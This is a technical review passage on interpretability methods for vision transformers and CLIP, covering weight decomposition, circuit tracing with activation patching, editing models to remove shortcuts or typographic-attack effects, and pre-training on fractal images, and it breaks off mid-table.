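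In a more practical test, the researchers replaced all the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions. Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet or on smaller datasets of cars, flowers and pets. The information missing from the descriptions therefore matters little for recognising such objects, although it could matter for other tasks.

They also searched CC12M for the images whose CLS vectors were most similar to each direction. According to a language model that accepts images, these usually matched the descriptions, especially in the last layer. This supports the names, but it doesn't show that the head writes in that direction when the model processes those images.

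The reading directions are harder to interpret. In a head that deals with colours, SITH describes one pair as reading orange and writing purple, and another as reading yellow and writing blue. Taken literally, an orange patch would push the image's vector towards purple, which would be odd for a model that recognises colours. The descriptions fit reading directions slightly less well than writing directions, possibly because the final projection does not suit vectors from earlier in the network.

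The sign adds to the difficulty because a token that points away from $u_i$ makes the head write $-v_i$, which may mean something quite different from $v_i$. SITH's non-negative sum describes only one of these two directions.

### Editing CLIP with the descriptions

If the descriptions are right, removing the directions that represent backgrounds should help CLIP recognise birds against unusual backgrounds. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. They had a language model score each of the 4,096 descriptions from 1 to 5 for how much it concerned a background or location, then set the singular value to zero for every direction whose description scored 3 or higher.

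| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random singular values set to zero | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular values chosen with SITH set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This result is the best evidence for SITH. The edit used no bird photographs, and the random edit made the model slightly worse, so the descriptions evidently identify many of the directions that matter.

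SITH's advantage over TextSpan is much less certain. Using TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the chosen heads' outputs with averages over images instead of zeros, which raised worst-group accuracy in the Large model from 47.7% to 72.9%, slightly more than SITH achieved. An analyst with suitable images may therefore gain little from SITH's finer edit. TextSpan's benefit was much smaller in the Huge model, where worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. SITH's result covers only the Large model.

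Removing unsafe content worked much less well. Gentile and colleagues zeroed the singular values of directions strongly linked to violence, nudity and similar subjects, and set those of moderately linked directions to −1, which reverses what the head writes. They then searched a mixture of safe and unsafe items and counted how often the right safe item appeared in the first ten results. Other researchers trained a model called Safe-CLIP specifically to remove unsafe content.

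| Query | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP edited with SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe text | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

For unsafe text queries, the edit made almost no difference, possibly because it changes only the image encoder, so an unsafe text still produces the same vector as before. Safe-CLIP did far better on unsafe queries, but it started from OpenAI's CLIP, so the comparison isn't exact. Both the edited and unedited models did better than Safe-CLIP on safe queries.

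In a third test, the researchers rescaled every singular value according to how relevant its description was to a classification task. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% for flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% for aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% for textures. These gains are too small to be strong evidence that the descriptions are correct, although random rescaling lowered accuracy slightly on all three datasets.

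### Reading what fine-tuning changed

SITH may be more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices in CLIP's last four layers on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, and the writing directions hardly changed. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' conclusion from PatchSAE that adaptation mostly reuses existing concepts. Unlike PatchSAE's dictionary, SITH doesn't depend on training images. The fine-tuning changed only a small part of the network, so the directions might change more if all the weights could change.

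The researchers then subtracted the old value-output matrix from the new one and decomposed the difference:

$$\Delta W=W_{VO}^{\text{new}}-W_{VO}^{\text{old}}.$$

After fine-tuning on pets, the main directions of $\Delta W$ had descriptions such as "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau". After fine-tuning on birds, the descriptions included "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". A language model rated most of the directions as relevant to the new task.

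That judgement was generous, because one relevant concept out of five was enough, and anything to do with nature counted as relevant to flowers. Even so, the specific breeds and species are persuasive. If a company releases a fine-tuned CLIP but not its fine-tuning images, an analyst could compare the model with the public original to get a rough idea of what the images show. The method can't do this for the original training data, because the comparison would need the model's initial random weights, which developers rarely publish.

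### What the value-output matrix leaves out

A singular value gives the strength of a direction but not how often the model uses it. In the two-by-two example, suppose tokens from real images usually have $x\cdot u_1=0.1$ and $x\cdot u_2=4$. The head typically writes 1 along $v_1$ and 20 along $v_2$, although $v_1$ has twice the strength. A direction may also have no effect if the attention weights never select the relevant patches. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that both factors matter, and measuring either requires images.

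SITH can therefore suggest that a head in OpenAI's CLIP is able to write information about barcodes, but it can't show that barcodes made up much of the training data or that the head writes this information when the model processes a customer's photographs.

The SVD also gives perpendicular directions, but a model's features need not be perpendicular. Two related concepts, such as "beach" and "ocean", may have similar vectors, and one singular vector could then represent their sum and another their difference. If a head can write hundreds of concepts, some of its 64 directions must represent more than one.

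SITH's tests leave out 320 of the Large model's 384 heads, all in the first twenty layers. Among the layers tested, descriptions fit less well in layer 20 than in layer 23. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers represent simpler properties, which ConceptNet describes less well, and that the final projection is less suited to those layers. They haven't yet extended the analysis to the feed-forward parts or to the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. The feed-forward parts contribute little directly to the output of OpenCLIP's models, but they may strongly affect what later heads receive.

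The vocabulary also has gaps. ConceptNet 5.5 dates from 2017, so it has no entry for a logo designed in 2020. COMP would describe a direction for that logo with older concepts, and a poor reconstruction might be the only sign of the mismatch. But adding a word to the vocabulary is much easier than finding training images. Gentile and colleagues used a list that includes sexual and violent terms, because a cleaned list would have lacked words for the directions they wanted to remove.

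SITH is promising but largely untested on models whose training data is unavailable. LAION documents the main test model's training images, and the researchers used other image datasets to check the results. They also found heads for colours, locations and similar themes in two OpenCLIP models and MobileCLIP, but reported only examples for these. OpenAI's CLIP has the text encoder that SITH needs, so an analyst could run SITH on it and repeat the Waterbirds test.

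### Using class names instead of a text encoder

DINOv2 and RETFound have no matching text encoder, so their writing directions can't be matched to words in a joint space. An analyst could train a map from DINOv2's vectors to CLIP's, but that would require running images through both models, and the resulting descriptions would partly reflect how CLIP represents those images.

A model that has a classifier already contains some labelled directions. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used the classifier's weight matrix $E$, which has one row for each class. In a feed-forward part, every neuron has a set of output weights, which form a row of $W_{\text{out}}$ and determine what the neuron adds to the token. The researchers scaled all the rows to length 1 and calculated

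$$P=E\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}.$$

Each entry of $P$ is the cosine similarity between a class vector and the vector one neuron adds to the token. If the entry for "goldfinch" is high, activating that neuron pushes the token towards "goldfinch". The calculation needs no images, and it also works for the output weights of the attention layers.

For each class, Vilas and colleagues found the best match in every layer. In the deeper layers of nearly all the ViTs they tested, these matches were significantly closer than in a model with random weights, and the closest were in the feed-forward parts. They then used five ImageNet photographs per class to check whether the models use these neurons. In the second-to-last feed-forward parts, the most active neurons pointed to the correct class more often when the model classified an image correctly, which is good evidence that the similarities reflect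 something the model does. Only the ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using the CLS token showed little sign of this pattern.

The method shows what a neuron promotes but not what activates it. The "goldfinch" neuron might respond to yellow feathers, a beak or a thistle. In a language model, the analyst can often translate both the input and output weights into words. A ViT starts from pixels and ends with classes, so Vilas and colleagues interpreted only the output weights.

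It also misses any feature that doesn't affect the classifier's scores. If a Base ViT sorts images into 100 classes, at least 668 of the 768 independent directions in its final vector space have no effect on the scores. *SING* (2026) examines such directions by mapping a classifier's features into a vision-language space, and finds that they can carry information about colours, textures and backgrounds that class names can't reveal.

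An analyst could combine the two approaches by applying the SVD to a head of a ViT classifier and multiplying each writing direction by $E$. This would give a list of classes instead of ConceptNet phrases. It would work even if the developers pre-trained the model on private images, provided they fine-tuned it on named classes. However, if a clinic had fine-tuned RETFound to grade eye disease in five stages, the analyst could describe each direction only in terms of those five stages.

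### Splitting the weights by how the model uses them

Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of the weights that carry out separate computations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that writes all the weights $\theta$ as a sum of components,

$$\theta=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c,$$

and looks for components of which the model needs only a few on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach less costly and less sensitive to its settings, and tested it on small artificial models.

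*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later version, VPD. Like the SVD, VPD splits each weight matrix into parts that each have one reading direction and one writing direction. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so each of hundreds of concepts in one attention layer could have its own part.

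This freedom gives a matrix countless possible decompositions, and VPD uses data to choose between them. A small additional network estimates which parts matter for each input. Training then removes the other parts, completely or partially, in the combinations that change the model's output most, and adjusts the decomposition until the output stays nearly the same. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and changed its predictions about emotions by editing the parts by hand.

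All these methods need inputs because a part of the weights can be judged unnecessary only for a given input. If the inputs were all nature photographs, a part that processes writing would never seem to matter. It would not be lost as completely as a feature missing from a sparse autoencoder, since the parts and a leftover term must still add up to the original weights. But the methods would not properly separate it from other unused computations or show what it does.

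In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) also argue that the weights alone don't show which components a model uses. Their method, ASPD, learns activation features and weight components together, much like a sparse autoencoder in which each feature also switches one part of the weights on or off. They applied it to single matrices in language models with up to eight billion parameters. In one test, a language model was given five examples and had to identify the only one that didn't activate a particular component. For a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's components and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

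ASPD used two billion tokens of text for each matrix. For a ViT with 257 tokens per image, that would be about 7.8 million images, or six passes through ImageNet. The choice of images would matter as much as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another approach, L3D, which reconstructs gradients instead of weights. Each gradient is computed for a particular input, so L3D needs data too. None of these experiments involved a vision transformer, although Bushnaq and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to work with any architecture.

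The most practical version for a model such as RETFound may be the one in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026). It looks only for the parts of the weights that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computing power than decomposing the whole model. A clinic could use its own photographs as the target and find out which parts of RETFound process them, without needing the images from Moorfields.

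## Finding circuits without the original images or labels

An attention head's weights show what the head can write, but not whether it contributes to a particular decision. Researchers test this by changing what one component produces while the model processes an image and checking whether the answer changes. Repeating this for many components can reveal a circuit. These tests need images, which researchers usually take from ImageNet.

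### Patching one attention head

Activation patching compares two images that lead to different answers. Suppose a ViT labels one image "tabby cat" and another "Border collie". The analyst then takes three steps:

1. Run the cat image and store the output of every head and feed-forward part.
2. Run the dog image and record the scores for both classes.
3. Run the dog image again, but replace one component's output with the stored output from the cat image. The later layers recalculate everything that depends on it.

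*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) expresses the result as an indirect effect (IE) and compares it with the total effect (TE):

$$\mathrm{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}},\qquad \mathrm{TE}=\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score for "tabby cat" minus the score for "Border collie". The clean run uses the cat image and the corrupt run uses the dog image. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 1 after patching, the component has an indirect effect of 3 out of a total of 6, so it restores half of the difference by itself.

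Patching can also go the other way, from the dog image into the cat image. Joseph patched head 4 of layer 11 this way, and the model's answer changed to Border collie. The model had begun to distinguish both animals from a banana at the eighth layer, so this head probably passes on information that earlier layers computed.

Ablation needs no second image, only a constant to put in place of the component's output, either zero or a typical value.

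For an ImageNet classifier, ImageNet supplies the class scores to measure, the contrasting images and the typical values for ablation. An analyst of DINOv2 or RETFound has to find substitutes for all three.

### Choosing an output to measure

Using ImageNet's classes for everything leads to odd results, such as the "abaya" label in Joseph's patch-by-patch test. Joseph calls this method the "emoji logit lens" because it shows each predicted class as an emoji. A logit lens can also feed a vector from an intermediate layer straight into the final classifier, skipping the layers in between. In the photograph of a cat in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat a dog when given the vectors entering layer 9, but labelled it correctly one layer later. In another photograph, it labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel".

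The problem arises partly because the classifier learned from final CLS vectors, not from patches or earlier layers. Tracing a circuit back from the "bagel" score would explain why that score is high, but we might learn little about how the model represents apples. Joseph suggests training a small probe for each layer instead.

For CLIP, the analyst can measure how similar the image's vector is to a text's vector. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet's class names as the text, but any phrase would work, and computing its vector requires no images.

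DINOv2 has no text encoder. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, tried two replacements. The first is the average DINOv2 vector $\bar v_c$ of a set of example images of concept $c$, which gives the score

$$s_c(x)=\cos\big(v(x),\bar v_c\big),$$

where $v(x)$ is the vector of the image under study. This needs example images, and if every example of "angry" is red, the score will partly measure redness. The second replacement adds up the directions of the features most strongly associated with the concept, each multiplied by its activation on the image under study. The target then changes with the image, so a high score is partly built in. The two targets gave broadly similar circuits, which is reassuring.

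A trained probe is another option if the analyst has some labelled images. But Lepori and colleagues found that a probe can detect information in layers where changing that information no longer reliably affects the model's answer.

Measuring the activation of one internal feature is the option that needs no labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this for a feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. The feature's circuit begins with colour contrasts, which combine into a line detector, then a simpler curve detector, and finally the feature itself. The analyst still has to work out what the feature responds to.

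### Making a contrast pair

In a sentence, a researcher can replace one name with another without changing the other words. An image has no single token to swap, so many researchers add noise instead. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. This works with any image, but it produces activations that no photograph would, so the comparison combines the effect of losing the object with the model's reaction to the noise.

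In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) developed NOTICE, a scheme that uses pairs of images differing in one meaningful property. One of their datasets has photographs labelled by subject, verb and object, so they could pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. They also used photographs of faces with different expressions and of objects in different states. For some pairs, they used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, for example to move a man from sand to a chair.

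Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with photograph pairs and repainted pairs in BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. With noise, only the last feed-forward layer seemed to matter. With photograph pairs, the middle layers mattered too, and repainted pairs gave very similar results. The researchers conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because changing the text and earlier studies of transformers also point to the middle layers. Nobody knows the correct answer for BLIP, so this agreement doesn't prove their conclusion. The similar results from photographs and repainted images are still useful to an analyst who has no ready-made pairs.

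*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of corruption made little difference to its main result. It replaced the image with noise, solid black or solid white, then patched the text tokens' activations in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about positions and relations, the share of correct answers recovered varied by about one percentage point or less between corruptions. On recognition questions, it was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with either black or white. Patching every layer at once could hide differences between layers, where NOTICE found the disagreement.

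These experiments patched the parts of the models that process text, not their image encoders. The methods for making pairs should carry over to a plain ViT, but the findings about layers may not.

Two separate photographs also tend to have different backgrounds. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders cope well with such variation, but removing background directions from OpenCLIP raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 20 points, which gives reason to doubt this. Editing a single photograph avoids most of the problem. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a dataset that changes only the colour, size or texture of common objects, for instance by turning a yellow banana purple. An analyst could make a similar pair without any of Moorfields' images by painting red dots on a copy of another retinal photograph.

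### Averages over different images

Mean ablation uses a component's average output as the constant. If the component adds $c(x)$ directly to a score, its measured importance on image $x$ is

$$I_D(x)=c(x)-\bar c_D,$$

where $\bar c_D$ is its average contribution over image set $D$. Changing the set can even change which component looks most important.

Suppose a classifier built on RETFound gives a photograph a high score for eye disease. Head A responds to the general appearance of a retina, and head B responds to small red dots.

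| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution on this photograph | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over retinal photographs | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Average over ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Importance with the retinal average | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Importance with the ImageNet average | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Head B is eighteen times as important as head A with the retinal average, but head A is nearly twice as important as head B with the ImageNet average. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the photograph with different sets of images. A clinic that wants to know why this patient scored higher than its other patients should average over its own photographs, even if it could get the Moorfields archive. Setting the outputs to zero avoids having to choose images, but a head that contributes 2.9 to almost every retinal photograph may never be near zero in use.

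The choice of image collection matters less for sparse features. The residual replacement model uses each feature's median activation over ImageNet. If a feature is inactive on more than half of the images in each of two collections, its median is zero in both, so switching between them changes nothing.

### Circuits made of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces circuits in Base versions of a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on ImageNet for each layer's residual stream. The features are the nodes of the circuit, and each connection runs from a feature $u$ in one layer to a feature $d$ in the next. The method estimates the connection's importance from gradients:

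$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u').$$

Here $m$ is the measured output, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. The three factors are how strongly $d$ affects the output, how strongly $u$ affects $d$, and how far $u$ is from its median. The method chooses the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that contribute most to those, and so on back to the start. It averages each feature over all tokens, so a circuit shows what the model detected but not where in the image.

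For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit in the supervised ViT starts with features for green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that activates only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

A circuit $C$ is faithful if it preserves most of the output of the whole model $G$:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

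where $\varnothing$ is a circuit with no features. If the class score is 10 for the whole model, 2 for the empty circuit and 8 for the chosen circuit, faithfulness is 75%. The paper averages this over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 images from ImageNet's validation set.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by the method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
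| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons chosen by the method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The results are good for all three models, though best for the one trained on ImageNet's labels. The training images could explain this ranking, since DINOv2's resemble ImageNet more than CLIP's do. The autoencoders' training can't be the whole explanation, because the neuron circuits, which don't use autoencoders, give the same ranking.

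But the models also learned in different ways, which could matter just as much. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a supervised ViT with MAE. Both were trained on ImageNet and had almost the same architecture, yet the layers with the largest number of important neurons in one model had the smallest number in the other. So access to the training data would not be enough to predict where a circuit lies.

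In the paper's most practical test, the researchers looked for shortcuts, such as the graffiti on many of ImageNet's freight cars. The circuit for one photograph included a graffiti feature. They searched for such features in seven classes, using one photograph per class, and ablated them. They then measured how well the model distinguished images of the real object from images showing only the shortcut. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all of a class's training images, reached 0.917.

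One photograph did almost as well as the full training set, which is encouraging for anyone who lacks that set. But earlier research had already shown that the seven classes had shortcuts, and the autoencoders had been trained on all of ImageNet.

### Circuits made of connections

Vi-CD, a method from Żukowska and colleagues, uses the model's own attention heads and feed-forward parts as nodes instead of learned features. Whatever one part adds to the residual stream can reach every later part, and each such route is an edge. To limit the number of edges, all the heads in a layer share one receiving node.

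For the contrast images, they used a dataset in which software had cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs and filled the gap with plausible background. Vi-CD starts with every edge and tests them one at a time. If $r_u(x)$ is what part $u$ adds on the original image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ what it adds on the altered one, a later part $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big],$$

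where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is still in the circuit and 0 if not. When switching an edge to the altered image hardly changes the class score, the method removes it for good.

The tests used a supervised Base ViT and an OpenCLIP model trained on DataComp, a public collection of captioned web images. For the ViT, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. In both models, the best competing method, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

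This measure of faithfulness is lenient. The test images for a zebra circuit are all zebras, so the measure would not detect a circuit that also labelled horses "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and using the result to tell the classes apart.

They also traced how text in an image causes CLIP to misclassify it. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word such as "espresso" to a photograph of something else, and the model gives the word as its answer. The contrast pair is the same photograph with and without the word. Vi-CD finds the edges that carry the word's influence, and the researchers then subtract the direction associated with the text at those edges.

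| Added text | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

The edit reduced accuracy only slightly, at least for the first two kinds of text. That is the finding, rather than the 90% fall in attack success, because the researchers chose the strength of the edit to produce that fall. Editing the same number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but prevented far fewer attacks, which is good evidence that the attack works through the circuit.

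Another experiment shows why the control matters. The researchers used circuits for three kinds of gun to stop CLIP from matching ordinary photographs with captions altered to mention danger. The error rate fell from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, but using random edges instead also lowered it, to about 9%.

Typographic attacks are especially convenient when the training data is missing, because anyone can add words to any photograph. Writing "orange" around the border misled the model on 83.2% of images, but "bannister" misled it on only 0.4%. The study traced circuits only for 13 effective words.

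### Circuits traced on icons

Ding and colleagues studied how ViTs recognise abstract ideas such as "angry", which have no single appearance. They suspected that models rely on concrete things that commonly stand for the idea, such as flames or a scowling face, a substitution linguists call metonymy. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts from Flaticon, an icon library, because icons have little background. They then traced circuits for 1,000 images in each of three groups: icons without the concept's name, icons consisting mainly of the name, and icons combining the name with a picture.

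The models were DINOv2 and the same OpenCLIP model that Żukowska and colleagues used. Instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders, the study used transcoders, which take the input of a feed-forward part and predict its output from a limited number of active features. An earlier feature $j$ then contributes to a later feature $i$ by approximately

$$a_j(x)\,\big(d_j\cdot e_i\big),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the earlier feature's activation on image $x$, $d_j$ is the direction it writes, and $e_i$ is the direction the later feature reads. This counts only the direct route through the residual stream and treats normalisation as simple rescaling.

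The transcoders, trained on ImageNet photographs, also worked well on icons. They accounted for 92% of the variation in CLIP's feed-forward outputs and 98% in DINOv2's. Replacing all twelve of CLIP's feed-forward layers with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. A transcoder trained on one kind of image can evidently remain accurate on a very different kind. These transcoders could use up to 1,024 active features per token, though, and transcoders with a stricter limit might transfer less well.

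In both models, features for colours and simple shapes dominated the circuits, while the share of features for objects and abstract ideas grew in later layers. Three people judged a sample of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where at least two of them agreed, they judged the feature to be specifically related to the concept in 74.6% of links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers mismatched features and concepts. The relation was metonymy in 45.6% of the real links.

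To test whether the circuits affect the answer, the researchers added noise to the features on the strongest paths. Strong noise on features that carried half of the measured flow cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh. Noise on the same number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect.

But the circuits were not enough on their own. When the researchers kept only the circuit and disrupted all other features, CLIP did about as badly as with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features recovered 50% of the original score, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. With a random circuit, restoring other features hardly helped. The circuit is therefore necessary but incomplete, and a diagram of it leaves out features the model needs.

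Ding and colleagues also had access to part of OpenCLIP's training data, because DataComp's captions are public. They tested whether the concrete concepts that matter most in a circuit are also the ones that appear most often with the abstract word in captions. The average correlation was only about 0.07, so they conclude that these circuits don't simply reflect caption statistics. But a caption may describe someone as angry without mentioning the flames in the picture, so the images might predict the circuits better.

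### The model's circuit or the images' circuit

Only some of these experiments used images from the model's own training source:

| Study | Model | Images traced | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Supervised ViT | ImageNet validation set | Same source |
| | DINOv2 | ImageNet validation set | Similar by design |
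| | CLIP | ImageNet validation set | Substitute |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Supervised ViT | ImageNet photographs | Same source, mostly actual training images |
| | OpenCLIP | ImageNet photographs | Substitute |
| Ding and colleagues | OpenCLIP and DINOv2 | Icons | Substitute |

The entry is "mostly actual training images" because each circuit used 128 photographs of a class, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

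A circuit arguably shows only the connections that are active on the chosen images. Suppose the direction that a "fire" feature writes and the direction that an "angry" feature reads have a dot product of 0.5. On an image where the fire feature has an activation of 4, it contributes 2 to the angry feature. On images without fire, it contributes nothing, although the dot product is still 0.5. An analyst who used only images without fire would leave this connection out of the circuit.

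Ding and colleagues similarly found that when the icons contained the written word, many of CLIP's circuits changed from early visual features to features for text, a pattern distinct from the others. An analyst who used only wordless icons would have missed this route to the same answer.

The contrast images also restrict the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues leave the background unchanged in each pair to keep background shortcuts out of the circuit. If a model recognises zebras partly by the surrounding grass, Vi-CD would tend to leave out the components that respond to grass, even if it used the original training images.

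Different samples from the same source also lead to different circuits. Żukowska and colleagues traced the circuit for each class twenty times, using a different set of 128 photographs each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they shared divided by the number of edges found in at least one of them. The average overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of equal size shared about 75% to 89% of their edges. Overlap increased steadily as the number of photographs per circuit rose from 8 to 128.

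The same experiment provides the best evidence that circuits belong to the model. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class, so each class has a stable core. Related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more of this core than unrelated ones. Edits based on circuits also worked on images that weren't used to find the circuits. Removing the graffiti feature found in one photograph helped on others, and the typographic edits worked on new random batches.

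Żukowska and colleagues interpret the varying edges as a sign that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that the circuit researchers find also depends on how they define the graph, select edges and measure faithfulness. Two different circuit diagrams may therefore describe much the same computation.

This evidence supports the claim that a model uses a particular circuit on a particular kind of image, but the model may have other ways of recognising a zebra. Nearly all the tests of generalisation used new ImageNet photographs. The transcoders also succeeded on icons, but this shows only that the features transfer, and the circuits may not.

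OpenCLIP would allow a direct test, because DataComp's images are available. An analyst could trace several zebra circuits with ImageNet photographs and several with zebra photographs from DataComp, using the same method and number of images. If the average overlap were 0.7 both within and between sources, the substitute images would have made no measurable difference. If it were 0.7 within sources but 0.4 between them, the substitutes would have changed the circuits. The analyst should then restrict the model to an ImageNet circuit and measure its accuracy on the DataComp photographs, since a different set of edges may still perform the same function.

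## Models pre-trained on fractals and other synthetic data

Unlike the training images of CLIP or RETFound, those of a ViT pre-trained on fractals are easy to regenerate. However, the ViT's features are harder to name, and photographs are unlike the images it was trained on.

### From a formula to a labelled image

Formula-driven supervised learning trains a network on images computed from a mathematical rule, and takes the labels from the rule's settings. FractalDB, the best-known collection, uses iterated function systems. Each system is a small set of maps that move a point $x$ in the plane:

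$$w_k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}a_k&b_k\\c_k&d_k\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}e_k\\f_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

The program starts with a point at (0, 0). It picks a map at random, uses it to move the point, draws a dot there, and repeats these steps thousands of times. Suppose there are three maps, which move the point halfway towards (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. If the program picks the second map and then the third, the point moves to (0.5, 0) and then to (0.25, 0.5). Eventually the dots form a triangle full of ever smaller triangular holes. Other coefficients give spirals, ferns or dust.

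*Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (Nakashima, Kataoka and colleagues, 2021) describes how FractalDB turns each set of coefficients into a class of 1,000 images. The program tries random coefficients and keeps those whose fractal fills enough of the picture. Multiplying one of the six coefficients by one of four factors gives 24 variants, or 25 with the original. Each is drawn with four ways of flipping the image and ten small brush patterns, which makes 25 × 4 × 10 = 1,000 images. The network then learns to predict which set of coefficients an image came from.

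To use the network on photographs, researchers replace its last layer with a new one for the classes they care about, then train all the weights on labelled photographs.

### How the results compare with ImageNet pre-training

Nakashima and colleagues fine-tuned very small ViTs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Pre-training on ten million fractals gave 97.6% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for ImageNet and 78.3% for no pre-training. In *Replacing Labeled Real-image Datasets with Auto-generated Contours*, Kataoka, Hayamizu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a Base ViT on ImageNet-1k. It reached 82.7% after pre-training on 21,000 classes of three-dimensional fractals, 81.8% after ImageNet-21k and 79.8% without pre-training. With a Tiny ViT, pre-training on ImageNet-21k gave slightly higher accuracy than the best synthetic set, 74.1% compared with 73.7%.

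*How to Sample High Quality 3D Fractals for Action Recognition Pre-Training?* (2026) uses fractals to pre-train video models. In *FDSML*, Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two fractals has coefficients closer to those of a third, rather than to predict classes. Their Tiny ViT matched ImageNet pre-training on CIFAR-10 (98.0% against 97.9%) but did far worse on a flower dataset (74.2% against 93.7%). Nakashima and colleagues had reached 98.3% on the same dataset with the original FractalDB, so the training recipe evidently matters a great deal.

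These scores are weak evidence of what a model learned from fractals, because fine-tuning changes every weight. Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) also tested frozen models in *Shaping Useful Noise*, training only a linear classifier on top. They trained Small ViTs on several kinds of synthetic image with DINO, which uses no labels. On ImageNet, the frozen fractal model scored 23.9%, compared with 20.3% for a model trained on pure noise and 29.2% for the best model trained on diffusion images. After fine-tuning, the scores were 56.7%, 52.3% and 59.6%.

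The study also measured how much each dataset differs from real photographs. It used a model of ImageNet's distribution to estimate how likely each image was, then compared the spread of these estimates with the spread for real photographs. On a scale from 0 (the same spread) to 0.5, the diffusion images scored 0.09 and fractals scored 0.43, close to the 0.50 for noise.

### Are contours what matters?

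Kataoka and colleagues noticed that a ViT trained on fractals attends mainly to their outlines, and proposed that such images are useful because of their contours. To test this, they drew contours without fractals. Their program starts with a stretched regular polygon and repeatedly copies it outwards, adding random wobbles, so that each image shows nested white outlines on black. The number of corners and other settings determine the class. The table compares the accuracy of Tiny ViTs that were pre-trained on different images and then fine-tuned.

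| Pre-training images | CIFAR-10 | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 11.6% |
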